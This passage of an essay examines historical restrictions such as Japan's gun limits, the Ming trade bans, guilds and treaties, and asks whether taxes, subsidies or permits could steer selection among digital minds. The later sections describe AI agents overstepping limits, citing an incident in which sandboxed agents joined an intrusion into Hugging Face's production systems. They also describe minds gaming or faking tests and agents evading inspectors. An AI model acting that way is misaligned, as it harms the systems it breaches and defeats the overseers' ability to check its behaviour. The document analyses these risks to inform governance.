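The best-known case is Japan's supposed abandonment of firearms. By the usual account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese then gave them up. *A Giant Step Back*, a review of the book by Watt (1979), summarises the story. In the 1590s Japan could land 40,000 gunners in Korea, and Perrin thought it probably had more and better guns than any European nation. But the samurai had spent their lives mastering the sword and hated being at the mercy of quickly trained peasants. From 1603 the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who had won the civil war, made gunmaking a state monopoly and allowed very little of it. Perrin concluded that people can control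 technology, and Kirkus Reviews (1979) called the episode "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

Watt doubted that a closed, feudal country at peace could prove so much. Japanese historians have a more basic objection, which is that the guns never went away. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors owned 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After the Shimabara revolt of 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the remaining rebels in his domain, but his successor gave them back in 1639 because villagers needed them against boar and deer.

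*Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation during the Tokugawa period, but gunmaking shrank. The smiths of Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but about 500 a year or fewer by around 1700. At Nagahama the government paid gunsmiths a stipend whether they made guns or not, so that they wouldn't be tempted to make illegal ones. Japanese officials knew of the flintlock, a better design, from 1643, but it never spread.

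The shoguns froze the improvement of guns and mostly stopped their use against people. Enomoto describes how villages decided who could be trusted with a gun, sealed guns that nobody was using, and in one case refused to let a man keep his because they thought him selfish. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, even during protests. This is much closer to steering than to blocking, and in one way it is more encouraging than Perrin's version, because the restraint held for two centuries even though farmhouses all over the country had guns.

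The shoguns also limited foreign contact, partly to stop regional lords from getting rich or buying weapons abroad. They expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and confined the Dutch, the only Europeans still allowed to trade, to a small island at Nagasaki. At home they made the lords travel regularly to Edo, now Tokyo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. The expense left the lords little money for armies.

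Outsiders ended this arrangement. Prologue Magazine's *Treaty of Kanagawa* (2004) recounts how Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy entered Tokyo Bay with four ships in July 1853 and returned with nine in March 1854. The Japanese then agreed to open two ports to American ships in need of supplies and to admit an American consul. The shogunate was by then too weak to rearm the country by itself. Galindo García explains that it had to let the lords rearm too, even though they might become too powerful to control. In 1868 an alliance led by two of their domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the shogunate.

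The system showed signs of strain before Perry came. Between 1805 and 1839 officials issued repeated edicts against armed gangs and hidden guns, and they mostly registered the guns they found instead of punishing the owners. But nobody can say how long the system would have lasted if no foreign fleet had arrived.

### Ming sea bans and European guilds

In the 1370s, the Ming emperors of China banned their subjects from trading overseas, with penalties up to death. According to *The Political Economy of the East Asian Maritime World* (2020), China's maritime trade languished until the 1520s, when a Japanese mining boom drew Chinese merchants to Japan for silver, which China badly wanted. The government called these smugglers "Japanese pirates" and eliminated many of their leaders in campaigns between 1548 and 1557. The smuggling continued, and the Ming lifted the ban in 1567.

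Enforcing Ming China's trade ban may have increased piracy. *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China* (2014) compares coastal prefectures during the crackdown of 1550–1567. Pirate attacks rose 1.3 times more in the prefectures best suited to making silk, where people lost the most trade because of the ban.

The long quiet period before the 1520s was therefore a poor guide to how strong the ban was. Suppose the authorities catch one smuggler in three, who loses the whole cargo. If we ignore the risk of execution, a voyage breaks even when the cargo sells for 1.5 times what it cost. At 1.4 times, no sensible merchant sails, and the ban looks perfect. At twice the cost, with the same enforcement, voyages make a good profit on average, and merchants can spend it on more ships. A limit on copying minds could look just as secure until cheaper hardware or a new kind of work made an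 illegal copy worth running.

European guilds lasted longer than the Ming ban, although they had competitors nearby. A guild was an association of masters in one trade that held a legal monopoly in its town or region. The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie, who analysed 17,384 observations of guilds in 23 European societies over nine centuries, concludes that they existed mainly to enrich their members. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) quotes a fourteenth-century Catalan writer who feared that a shoemaker who used new tools to make 70 pairs of shoes a day, where others made 20, would ruin a hundred or two hundred colleagues. Guilds lobbied against new devices, forbade members to use new processes and boycotted goods from places that allowed them.

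Innovators often got around guild restrictions by moving. By 1782, 85 percent of cotton manufacturing in Normandy, and all of its glass, paper and metal industries, operated in small enclaves without guilds. The machines of the Industrial Revolution first appeared in places like Manchester and Birmingham, which had no guilds. In the Rhineland, which had many small states, an entrepreneur opposed by the local guilds could get a factory permit from the state next door. Some historians see guilds more favourably and point to masters who invented or adopted new techniques. Ogilvie accepts that this happened but finds that guilds' net effect on innovation was negative.

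Yet outside competition was slow to end the guilds. France abolished them only in 1791, after a revolution, and then did the same in countries it conquered. Austria, Spain and many German states kept theirs into the 1860s or later. In Ogilvie's explanation, the guilds' costs were spread thinly over customers, workers and excluded competitors, while a small group of masters and officials shared the gains and could organise easily. When the finance minister Turgot tried unsuccessfully to abolish the French guilds in 1776, he warned the king that people at court were making money from them.

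People also broke guild rules constantly, but Ogilvie argues in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds* that the rules still had real effects, because people would not have paid to join guilds, bought exemptions or moved away to escape the rules if nobody enforced them. A restriction that people often break can last for centuries if its enforcers profit from it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect consciousness or leisure, since guilds protected their own members' incomes, and it isn't obvious who would profit in the same way from protecting digital minds that work less.

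### Holding out in a protected place

The Amish show that a small group can restrict technology while its neighbours keep adopting it. Elizabethtown College, whose Young Center studies Anabaptist groups, lists what the Old Order Amish forbid, including owning cars, televisions and personal computers and taking electricity from the public grid. Each church district, of roughly sixteen to twenty households, has its own, usually unwritten rules, called the *Ordnung*. Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* describes how members review these rules twice a year, before communion. A church might forbid power tools in a woodworker's home workshop but allow a builder to use them on houses for outsiders.

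Amish rules on technology change over time. The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes an argument in one settlement over the "black-box phone", a landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the mobile network. When plugged into a car's cigarette lighter, it is effectively a mobile phone.

Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* reports that the North American Amish population rose from about 177,910 in 2000 to 410,955 in 2025. The United States population grew by only about a fifth in the same period. Selection, in the sense of who becomes more common, is favouring people who gave up a great deal of productive technology, because large families and children who stay Amish matter more to their growth than output per worker does.

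That depends on a state that keeps order and doesn't make them compete to survive. Amish districts need no army, and EBSCO's *Amish Culture* notes that US law exempts them from the military draft, from Social Security and from some schooling requirements. They would be in a very different position if the state needed every possible soldier, or if digital minds could outbid them for land. The statistics also slightly overstate how well the restrictions work. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) counts only groups that travel by horse and buggy, so a congregation that takes up driving drops out of the total. The Amish are also one of the sects that lasted, whereas the Shakers, who practised celibacy, once had several thousand members and now have only a handful.

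Distance can protect a society's way of life without the help of a state, at least for a while. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Andaman Islands, still live by hunting, fishing and gathering, though they make arrowheads from the iron of wrecked ships. For most of their history, hardly anyone had a reason to land there. Today the Indian government forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles, and in 2018 the islanders killed an American missionary who ignored the rule. Their neighbours the Great Andamanese had no such protection. The British founded a penal colony among them in 1858, and disease and violence reduced them from several thousand people to 19 by 1961. The two groups fared differently because of what outsiders wanted and, later, what a much stronger state chose to prevent, which had little to do with how firmly either group held to its way of life.

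### Agreements among many states

The most successful global restriction so far is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, and use of the chemicals it covers has fallen by about 99 percent. It helped that few companies made the chemicals, substitutes soon became affordable, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change.

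Even so, some producers broke the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Another team traced 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level. But the breach had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it, even though CFC-11 mixes into the air, where laboratories around the world can measure it. In five years, a population of digital minds that doubled every ten days could double more than 180 times if it had enough hardware.

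The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, restricts who may have nuclear weapons but does not abolish them. It recognises five nuclear powers. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and have built nuclear weapons, while North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The International Atomic Energy Agency has also found six countries, including North Korea, in breach of their inspection agreements. Still, nuclear weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built.

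The Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of why so few states have nuclear weapons. Weapons-grade material is hard to make, and many states that could have made it had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. The states that went ahead did so mostly because they feared particular enemies, a motive that would disappear under a singleton. But having four of nearly 200 states outside the treaty is tolerable only because bombs don't copy themselves. If they did, the treaty would have failed in 1974, when India held its first nuclear test.

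The effort to prevent human reproductive cloning looks like a cleaner success. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone since. The United Nations adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, but it is not binding, and no binding worldwide ban exists. The enforceable prohibitions are in national laws. It is hard to know how much cloning these laws have prevented, because few people want a clone and the technique is still very inefficient. When researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys by the same basic method, they implanted embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies.

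Restrictions on heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants may inherit, have clearly been breached. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. The public found out through a journalist and He's own videos, not through inspectors. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, five of them with possible exceptions. None expressly permitted them.

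Punishing He Jiankui may be enough to discourage others, since a clinic that edits embryos needs patients, doctors and a reputation. The punishment didn't undo the edits, but this matters little so far because the three edited children can't have many descendants for several decades. An unauthorised digital mind could have thousands of descendants before its creator went on trial.

### How farming spread without anyone choosing it

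Farming is the opposite case, in which nobody restrained competition. Assadi uses it as his main historical example of an outcome that people didn't choose. Farmers got more food from a given area of land than foragers did, so they became more numerous and tended to win conflicts over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi answers that it wasn't a mistake, because no one was in a position to decide.

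Much of the evidence that farming made people worse off comes from skeletons. People at Dickson Mounds in Illinois took up intensive maize farming around the twelfth century. Compared with earlier skeletons from the site, those from after the change show many more defects in tooth enamel, which form when a child is ill or badly fed, and about four times as many signs of anaemia. Studies from many other regions, though not all, also find that people were shorter and had more disease after they took up farming.

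In their 1992 paper *The Osteological Paradox*, the anthropologist James Wood and three colleagues attacked the reasoning behind such studies. Disease takes time to mark bone, so someone who dies quickly leaves an undamaged skeleton, while someone who survives for years with the same disease leaves a damaged one. More damage in a cemetery might therefore mean that people were surviving illnesses that used to kill them. Cemeteries also contain only the dead, who were frailer than others of their age, and a growing population buries more children, which changes the average even if people's health stays the same.

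The first of these problems affects height less, and genetic data have addressed another, the possibility that farmers were shorter because of their ancestry. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the skeletal heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Early farmers were on average about 3.8 centimetres shorter than earlier foragers, after accounting for genetic differences. The statistical evidence for this gap was modest, and height is only a rough measure of childhood health, but together with the older studies this result makes a decline in health more likely than not, at least in some places.

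Ancient DNA supports the other half of Assadi's story. Most of Europe's first farmers descended from migrants from what is now Turkey, so farming spread there largely because farmers multiplied and moved, and less because foragers saw its advantages and copied it. Farming could spread despite worse health because farmers had more children, much as a type of digital mind could spread without its members being any better off. The example doesn't show that a world government would have kept people foraging. Some foragers chose to farm, and their descendants eventually got antibiotics and much longer lives. A council of foragers could not have foreseen those benefits.

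### Did they fail from outside or from within?

The cases are easier to compare side by side.

| Restriction | Who enforced it | How long it lasted | Outside competition | What ended or breached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese limits on guns and foreign contact | The shogunate | About 215 years | Almost none until 1853 | American warships, then domestic rivals |
| Ming ban on private sea trade | The emperors | About 190 years, with lapses | Foreign buyers and sellers | Smuggling by Chinese merchants |
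| Guild rules | Guilds and rulers | Centuries | Other towns and states | Loss of political support, revolution, conquest |
| Amish limits on technology | Church districts | Over a century, continuing | Strong, but the state keeps the peace | Some groups have relaxed them |
| Isolation of North Sentinel | The islanders, later India | Probably thousands of years, continuing | Rare visitors | Occasional landings |
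| Ozone treaty | Nearly all states | Since 1989, continuing | None | Illegal CFC-11 in the 2010s |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Most states | Since 1970, continuing | Four nuclear states | Withdrawal and secret programmes |
| Bans on heritable gene editing | National governments | Decades, continuing | Countries without clear laws | Three edited children |

Outside rivals are the most decisive cause in the table, but not the most common. Japan's freeze ended after a stronger foreign power arrived, France abolished guilds in countries it conquered, and foragers similarly lost their land to stronger outsiders. A singleton would be safe from such defeats. It would also benefit from having no enclaves, since guild rules would have been harder to escape if they had also applied in Manchester and the state next door.

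The Ming ban failed mainly because the emperors' own subjects broke it. They had foreign partners, but their profit came from price differences, which can also exist within one territory. The CFC-11 producers and He Jiankui also did what their own governments had forbidden. A revolution ended the French guilds, but its causes were not purely domestic, since the costs of war with Britain had helped to bankrupt the crown.

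Internal breaches are therefore normal, and their importance seems to depend on whether they grow. The profits from smuggled silver paid for more smuggling. Illegal CFC-11 saved some foam makers money, but they had legal alternatives, and a crackdown was enough. He Jiankui went to prison for gene editing, and his work did not bring him a stream of customers. Copying digital minds would grow as silver smuggling did if each copy could earn enough to pay for the next, unless the enforcer controlled the hardware needed for copying.

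Hanson expects a different internal failure. He warns on Overcoming Bias that whatever structures people build to override competition would slowly decay and eventually bring civilisation down with them. None of these cases is a clear example. Japan comes closest to a test, because for two centuries the shoguns had no serious challenger at home and few visitors from abroad, and by the end their government was short of money and losing control. But Perry's arrival cut the test short. The Ming dynasty lasted another 77 years after ending its ban in 1567, and its officials were arguably repairing a bad policy, which is a sign of health in a government. A similar reversal by a singleton would still be a failure from Bostrom's point of view, because a singleton that survived by giving up its protection of eudaemonic minds would no longer serve the purpose for which it held power.

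### From centuries to forever

These cases can show how freezes fail, but they provide very little evidence about whether one could last permanently. The real record is short and full of breaches, but even 1,000 years of freezes with no outside rivals and no internal failures would not settle the question. A 0.3 percent annual risk of failure would still produce a record that good one time in twenty. A power with that risk would have about a 5 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and roughly one chance in ten trillion of lasting 10,000.

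The historical record also covers few generations. Japan's freeze lasted about nine human generations. Digital minds that doubled every ten days would go through that many in three months. But a software enforcer could also react faster than any shogun.

The choice of cases adds a bias that is hard to correct. Perrin wrote about Japan because the story was so odd. Historians rarely write books about bans that collapsed within a year, or about bans that worked so well that people forgot what had been banned. The cases historians know best lasted long enough to be interesting and then ended dramatically.

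Modern restraint may also be misleading because it may depend on temporary conditions. Assadi notes that many countries now accept practices that put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which are generally more dangerous. Like Hanson in his essay on the dream time, he attributes this to unusual wealth and rapid change, so selection may eliminate such practices if growth and invention slow down. The ozone and nuclear treaties both date from this period.

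He also gives a reason why the future might be easier to control than the past. For most of history, nobody had the means to govern the whole world, so past failures to do it are weak evidence that it can't be done. An artificial general intelligence that enforced the rules wouldn't grow old and hand over to successors who disagreed with it. It could use error correction to preserve detailed instructions, and if its goals drifted anyway, someone might restore an earlier version.

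All of this helps with succession, which wasn't the main problem in the cases above. Japan's seclusion survived nine changes of shogun, including one who tightened the gun rules and a successor who relaxed them. Silver and steamships undermined the restrictions by making violations more rewarding and giving outsiders new capabilities. An AI with perfectly stable goals might keep enforcing a ban long after Ming officials would have given up, but it would still need to find the smugglers.

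## Changing the rules so that valued traits pay

After concluding that no power could simply keep the competitive types from existing, Bostrom turns to steering, the approach he prefers. It would use laws, taxes and subsidies to change how much different traits earn. If smuggling is less profitable, an enforcer has fewer smugglers to find.

### Why prevention isn't enough

Random copying errors are relatively easy to control. Engineers could encrypt the control software of a self-copying machine so that any chance alteration would almost certainly wreck it instead of producing a new variant. Bostrom thinks even biological people could screen every embryo for unwanted mutations.

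But new kinds of mind would keep appearing by other routes. Uploads that share modules may combine them in ways nobody predicted, and enhancing one ability may change how a mind uses the others. A mind may also lose its interest in leisure through aging or persuasion. To prevent all this, a government would have to forbid experiment, enhancement and social change, which would create the static society that Bostrom rejects.

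Even then it would be too late, because some living people would already give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He would keep prevention as a supplement for cases where the harm is clear and easy to prevent, for example through a law against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

Screening could be quite useful as a supplement to taxes. Suppose taxes make a competitive type's share of the population shrink by 1 percent a year, while one ordinary mind in 10,000 turns into that type each year. The type then settles at about 1 percent of the population. If screening cuts the conversions to one in 100,000, the type settles at about 0.1 percent. Without the taxes, even a few converts would be enough for the type to take over.

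### Taxes, subsidies and permits to copy

Selection by rule already happens on a small scale. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the choices of developers, consumers and regulators affect which AI models people use, ban or copy, much as an environment affects which organisms survive. Bostrom would have a singleton make such choices deliberately.

The crudest rule would ban outsourcing, but Bostrom expects a tax to achieve the same goal at less cost. Suppose an upload saves $5 by renting a module to do its accounts and $500 by renting one to translate a contract. A ban would eliminate both savings. With a tax of $20 per job, the upload would do its own accounts and still rent the translator, so society would lose only $5 and the government would get $20 to spend on minds that stay whole.

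Bostrom would leave alone competitive agents that don't reduce the resources of eudaemonic minds. He also suggests limiting what non-eudaemonic agents may own. An agent that can't own anything can't pay for its own copies, though a human or corporate owner could still use the agent's earnings to pay for more.

Hanson meant his upload tax to compensate displaced workers, not to steer selection. He expected a taxed economy to grow more slowly than an untaxed one but faster than one without uploads, so there would be enough to leave everyone better off. He was less sure that politicians could identify the losers, since politicians have often missed deals that would benefit everyone. His tax was also flat, and steering selection would require different rates for different minds.

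Bostrom suggests separate tax codes for eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's warning against especially heavy taxes on uploads. Taxing an activity such as outsourcing would be safer than taxing a class of minds, because anyone could reduce their tax by changing their behavior.

Governments could also limit copying directly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask readers to imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict its use, perhaps by making parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or by issuing a fixed number of permits. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people would accept such rules for themselves, it may be fair to apply them to digital minds with the same ability to reproduce.

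A bond would slow copying without changing which type wins. If a copy's hardware costs $200,000 and the bond costs another $200,000, everyone can afford half as many copies with the same savings. The effect of a quota depends on who gets the permits. Auctioning them would cap the population but leave selection within it as strong as before, because an upload whose copy will clear $50,000 a year can outbid one whose copy takes time off and clears $40,000. Reserving half the permits for eudaemonic minds would guarantee them half the places, however inefficient they were.

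A government that pays subsidies per head needs some limit on the number of minds. A budget of $1 trillion gives a billion people $1,000 each. If a million digital minds have an equal claim and double every ten days, they number about a billion after 100 days, and the payment has fallen by about half. Thirty days later it is about $109. Shulman and Bostrom expect an equal basic income to fall below what a human needs to live on in this way. A subsidy for each eudaemonic mind would have the same flaw, because it would reward whoever made the most minds that barely qualified.

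### What a working tax would cost

Suppose competitive agents earn 10 percent a year on their wealth, and eudaemonic agents earn 8 percent because they spend some of their time on things that don't pay. Each group starts with $100 billion and reinvests its returns. Without a tax, the eudaemonic agents' share of total wealth falls from 50 percent to about 14 percent in a century and about 0.01 percent in five centuries.

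Now suppose the government takes a tenth of the competitive group's returns and gives the money to the eudaemonic group. In the first year, the competitive agents earn $10 billion, pay $1 billion and keep $9 billion. The eudaemonic agents earn $8 billion and receive $1 billion. Both groups grow by 9 percent, so each still has half.

This balance corrects itself. If the competitive group gets ahead, the same tax raises more money for every dollar the eudaemonic group owns, and that group grows faster until it catches up. In the long run, the eudaemonic share settles at

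s = t × a ÷ (a − b),

where t is the tax rate, a is the competitive group's return and b is the eudaemonic group's. At a tax rate of 5 percent the share settles at a quarter, and at 1 percent it settles at a twentieth. A lawmaker who picks a rate somewhat too low therefore gets a smaller eudaemonic population, not its extinction.

The tax slows the whole economy of the taxed bloc to 9 percent growth a year, while a rival made up entirely of untaxed competitive agents grows by 10 percent. The bloc's size relative to the rival halves in about 76 years and falls to a hundredth of its starting value in about 500. If monitoring takes another half a percentage point off the bloc's growth, its relative size halves in about 50 years.

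*From Firms to Computation* (2025) treats this kind of contest as selection among sets of rules. In its model, monitoring costs reduce the fitness of the rules, and rules that promote cooperation spread if their benefits exceed their costs. A law against fraud might well meet that condition, but a subsidy for leisure would not if leisure reduces output. This is why Bostrom wants the power that pays the subsidy to have no outside rivals.

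The loss depends heavily on how much the bloc tries to protect.

| Eudaemonic share of wealth | Tax on competitive returns | Growth of the whole bloc | Time for the bloc to halve relative to its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 9.8% | About 380 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9% | About 76 years |
| 90% | 18% | 8.2% | About 42 years |

A power with rivals could thus maintain a small reserve of eudaemonic life for a long time. Shulman and Bostrom use similar reasoning about sharing resources between humans and digital minds that get far more well-being from the same resources. Giving humans 0.01 percent would take almost nothing from the digital minds, and in a vastly richer world it might give humans most of what they wanted. But how long the reserve could last depends on the speed of growth. If the percentages in the table applied per week rather than per year, as they might among uploads, 380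 years would shrink to about seven.

### What markets might do unaided

Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that eudaemonic minds could protect themselves just by spending their own money: insecure property, drifting tastes and free-riding. A defender of markets has some answer to each.

Bostrom accepts that eudaemonic agents could rob their competitors too, but he expects more wealth to flow towards the more productive side. A market-based reply is that everyone with savings needs courts that protect savings. Hanson wants uploads and humans to lend and sell through the same institutions partly for this reason, since a group that plunders its neighbours may be plundered next. This works well while the groups depend on each other, but less well once one group owns 99.99 percent of everything and would hardly notice losing the other's trust. Secure property rights also don't protect resources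 that nobody owns yet.

Minds worried that their tastes will drift could buy protection against unwanted change. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests *safety pacts*, in which a mind authorises agents it trusts to reverse any change it would not have approved beforehand. An upload could appoint a copy of itself made before the change. However, the minds most likely to lose interest in leisure may be the least likely to pay for such a service.

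Drift alone need not eliminate eudaemonic minds. Suppose 1 percent of them lose their taste for leisure in each generation and 0.1 percent of the others acquire it. If both kinds multiply equally fast, the eudaemonic share settles at about 9 percent, where converts from the larger group offset the losses. Drift becomes fatal to the eudaemonic minority when it is also at a competitive disadvantage.

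Free-riding is the hardest problem to solve. Suppose it would take $50 million to keep eudaemonic life going, and a million people would each gladly pay $100 if that made the difference. Organisers could ask everyone to pledge $60, with nobody paying unless 900,000 people sign. Signers wouldn't risk wasting their money, but people could still decline to sign in the hope that enough others would. A single rich admirer could avoid the problem by paying the full amount. This would be cheap if the aim was only to prevent extinction, because a mind can be stored as a file. Supporting a large living population would cost far more, so markets seem better able to prevent eudaemonic minds from going extinct than to keep them common.

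### Minds that evolve to pass the test

Taxing minds at different rates requires a way to tell them apart. Leisure leaves some evidence, such as hours a mind didn't bill to anyone, but the test would have to count each copy's own hours. Otherwise a thousand copies could all qualify because they remember the same holiday, taken before they were copied. Consciousness is much harder to test for, because theories disagree about what to look for. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that a breeder can act only on "external and visible characters", and a tax inspector would be limited in the same way.

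Suppose consciousness and leisure cost a mind $8,000 a year in lost earnings, and the government pays $10,000 a year to any mind that passes a test for them. If nobody can cheat, a eudaemonic mind ends up $2,000 ahead of a mind that lacks these traits and gets no subsidy. But if an unconscious mind can fake the traits for $1,000, it gains $9,000, which leaves the eudaemonic mind $7,000 behind it. Without the subsidy, the gap was $8,000. A larger subsidy wouldn't narrow the gap, because both minds collect it. Eudaemonic minds can outcompete imitators only if faking the traits costs more than having them.

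Basing the test on a scientific theory might make it easier to pass. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness precise enough to apply to computers seem to imply that extremely simple systems are conscious. An employer could then attach a tiny program that passes the test to each unfeeling worker and collect the subsidy.

Müller and colleagues raise a similar problem about breeding AIs for safety. As systems grow more complex, people can judge them only by how they behave, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. An AI that fails once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of completing a 10,000-task test without failing. If a million copies each did 100 tasks a day, together they would fail about 1,000 times a day.

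More capable minds would probably find the flaws in a test sooner. Lo and Zhao conclude that agents that can direct their own improvement may move faster towards whatever a mistaken criterion favours, without correcting the mistake. Their model keeps the criterion fixed across generations, whereas a lawmaker could revise a subsidy test after noticing that minds were gaming it. If the test is for consciousness, though, it isn't clear how the lawmaker would notice.

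Prices can also change traits that nobody meant to affect. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put twenty AI agents in a simulated market for arithmetic. All ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but each had a slightly different written instruction. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. One version of the market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Another did not fine mistakes but charged agents 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of the most profitable ones. Under either rule, agents lost an average of a little over 200 units in the first round, so most had to change or go bankrupt within about five rounds.

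After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37 to 94 percent in the market that fined mistakes and fallen from 37 to 10 percent in the market that charged for tokens. Agents that wrote out their working got more answers right but used more tokens, so accuracy fell as the charge eliminated the working. One surviving instruction described the agent as "a silent calculator". In a third version, where the experimenters removed agents at random, accuracy ended at 67 percent, so random changes to the instructions don't explain the fall.

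A simple change of rules turned the same starting population into two opposite kinds of agent, which is encouraging for Bostrom in one respect. But it also suggests how a well-meant tax could backfire. If conscious thought takes more computation than unconscious processing, a tax on computation to save electricity would favour minds without conscious thought. The agents never learned the payment rule and got no feedback, so the experiment didn't test whether they would deliberately game the rule. It also used only one model and one kind of task.

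### Selection for evasion

Minds that can't pass a test may be able to avoid taking it, which would give them the advantage Hendrycks expects law-breaking agents to have. In the tax example, honest competitive agents grow by 9 percent a year and a successful evader by 10 percent. If inspectors catch an evader once every twenty years on average, they have to take about a sixth of its wealth each time to cancel its advantage.

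A fine of that size would stop the average evader from spreading, but not the most skilful. An evader good enough to be caught only once in forty years would still grow by about 9.5 percent, faster than its honest neighbours. Inspectors would therefore face more skilful evaders over time, and would have to improve at the same rate or keep raising the fine.

It also matters whether checks apply to one copy at a time or to all copies at once. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) starts with an incident from the summer of 2026. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents a cybersecurity task, each in an isolated environment, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The paper then models agents in an environment that sometimes rewards completing a task and sometimes rewards good conduct. In its example, a lineage grows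 fastest in the long run when 80 percent of its copies pursue the task and 20 percent behave well, matching how often the environment rewards each choice.

In the simplest case, copies that make the wrong choice leave no descendants, so a lineage that always pursues the task ends the first time only good conduct is rewarded. Occasional enforcement would then select for lineages that keep a well-behaved minority as insurance. Even this result depends on the rewards changing for all copies at once. If inspectors checked copies independently, with the same odds, a large lineage would do best to have every copy pursue the task.

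Before regulators can reshape selection, they also need to know which AI systems can evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking five things: whether a system can start new copies, whether changes to it persist, what produces those changes, what decides which variants survive, and what outside tools it can reach. They would require developers to keep records of descent covering instructions, memories, tools and later modifications. Developers could not release an agent that can obtain cloud computing by itself, and each variant would carry a signature that they could revoke. Their plan builds on the proposal by Müller and colleagues to treat variants of a model as genetic material. The records of descent would let a regulator see which variants a new rule had made more common, except in unregistered lineages.

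Liability could discourage some harmful traits without an inspector. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson mentions holding all copies of a mind responsible for what any one of them does, with fines where possible and insurance to spread the risk. Insurers would presumably charge more to families with bad records, which could then afford fewer copies. This could select against theft and fraud, since victims have a reason to sue. But when a mind gives up its leisure or stops being conscious, there may be no victim to complain.

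### Who would write the tax code?

Taxpayers have a reason to get rid of a tax. In the worked example, repeal would give the competitive group $1 billion in the first year and cost the eudaemonic group the same amount, so the outcome might depend on which side was better organised. A million copies of one mind could probably agree on a campaign more easily than a million people with different hobbies. But the subsidy gives its recipients an income to defend, as guild privileges did for guild masters, whereas a ban on overwork alone would not. The recipients might also lobby to shut out new kinds of mind that deserved the subsidy just as much.

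If every mind had one vote, those that copied themselves fastest would soon outvote everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a large digital majority could then control transfer payments and the system of property rights. They suggest that a mind might have to share its voting power with its copies. If it made 999 copies, each of the thousand minds would have a thousandth of a vote. Nobody could then win an election by copying themselves, but a rich family of copies could still pay for lobbyists.

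Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to keep the protective rules, including when they design their successors. They compare the protection of humans in such a world with the support that people now give to expensive minorities, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. They ask whether it would be wrong to engineer minds to consent to an arrangement, even if the minds were later glad of it. The plan would work only if the minds stayed loyal to the rules as they learned and acquired new abilities. Such changes made Bostrom doubt in 2004 that anyone could prevent competitive types from arising.

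## Would the power itself last?

A tax on copying or a register of chips protects valued traits only while somebody enforces it. For a power to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, its chance of failing in any given year must be no more than about one in ten million. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) puts the average life of a premodern state at about 200 years. If the risk is constant, such a state has a one in 200 chance of ending each year. A coordinating power's yearly chance of failure would have to be nearly 50,000 times lower.

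Hanson doubts that large structures can last, because he thinks they decay from within. Other writers think AI could remove most of the causes of this decay.

### Why Hanson expects rot

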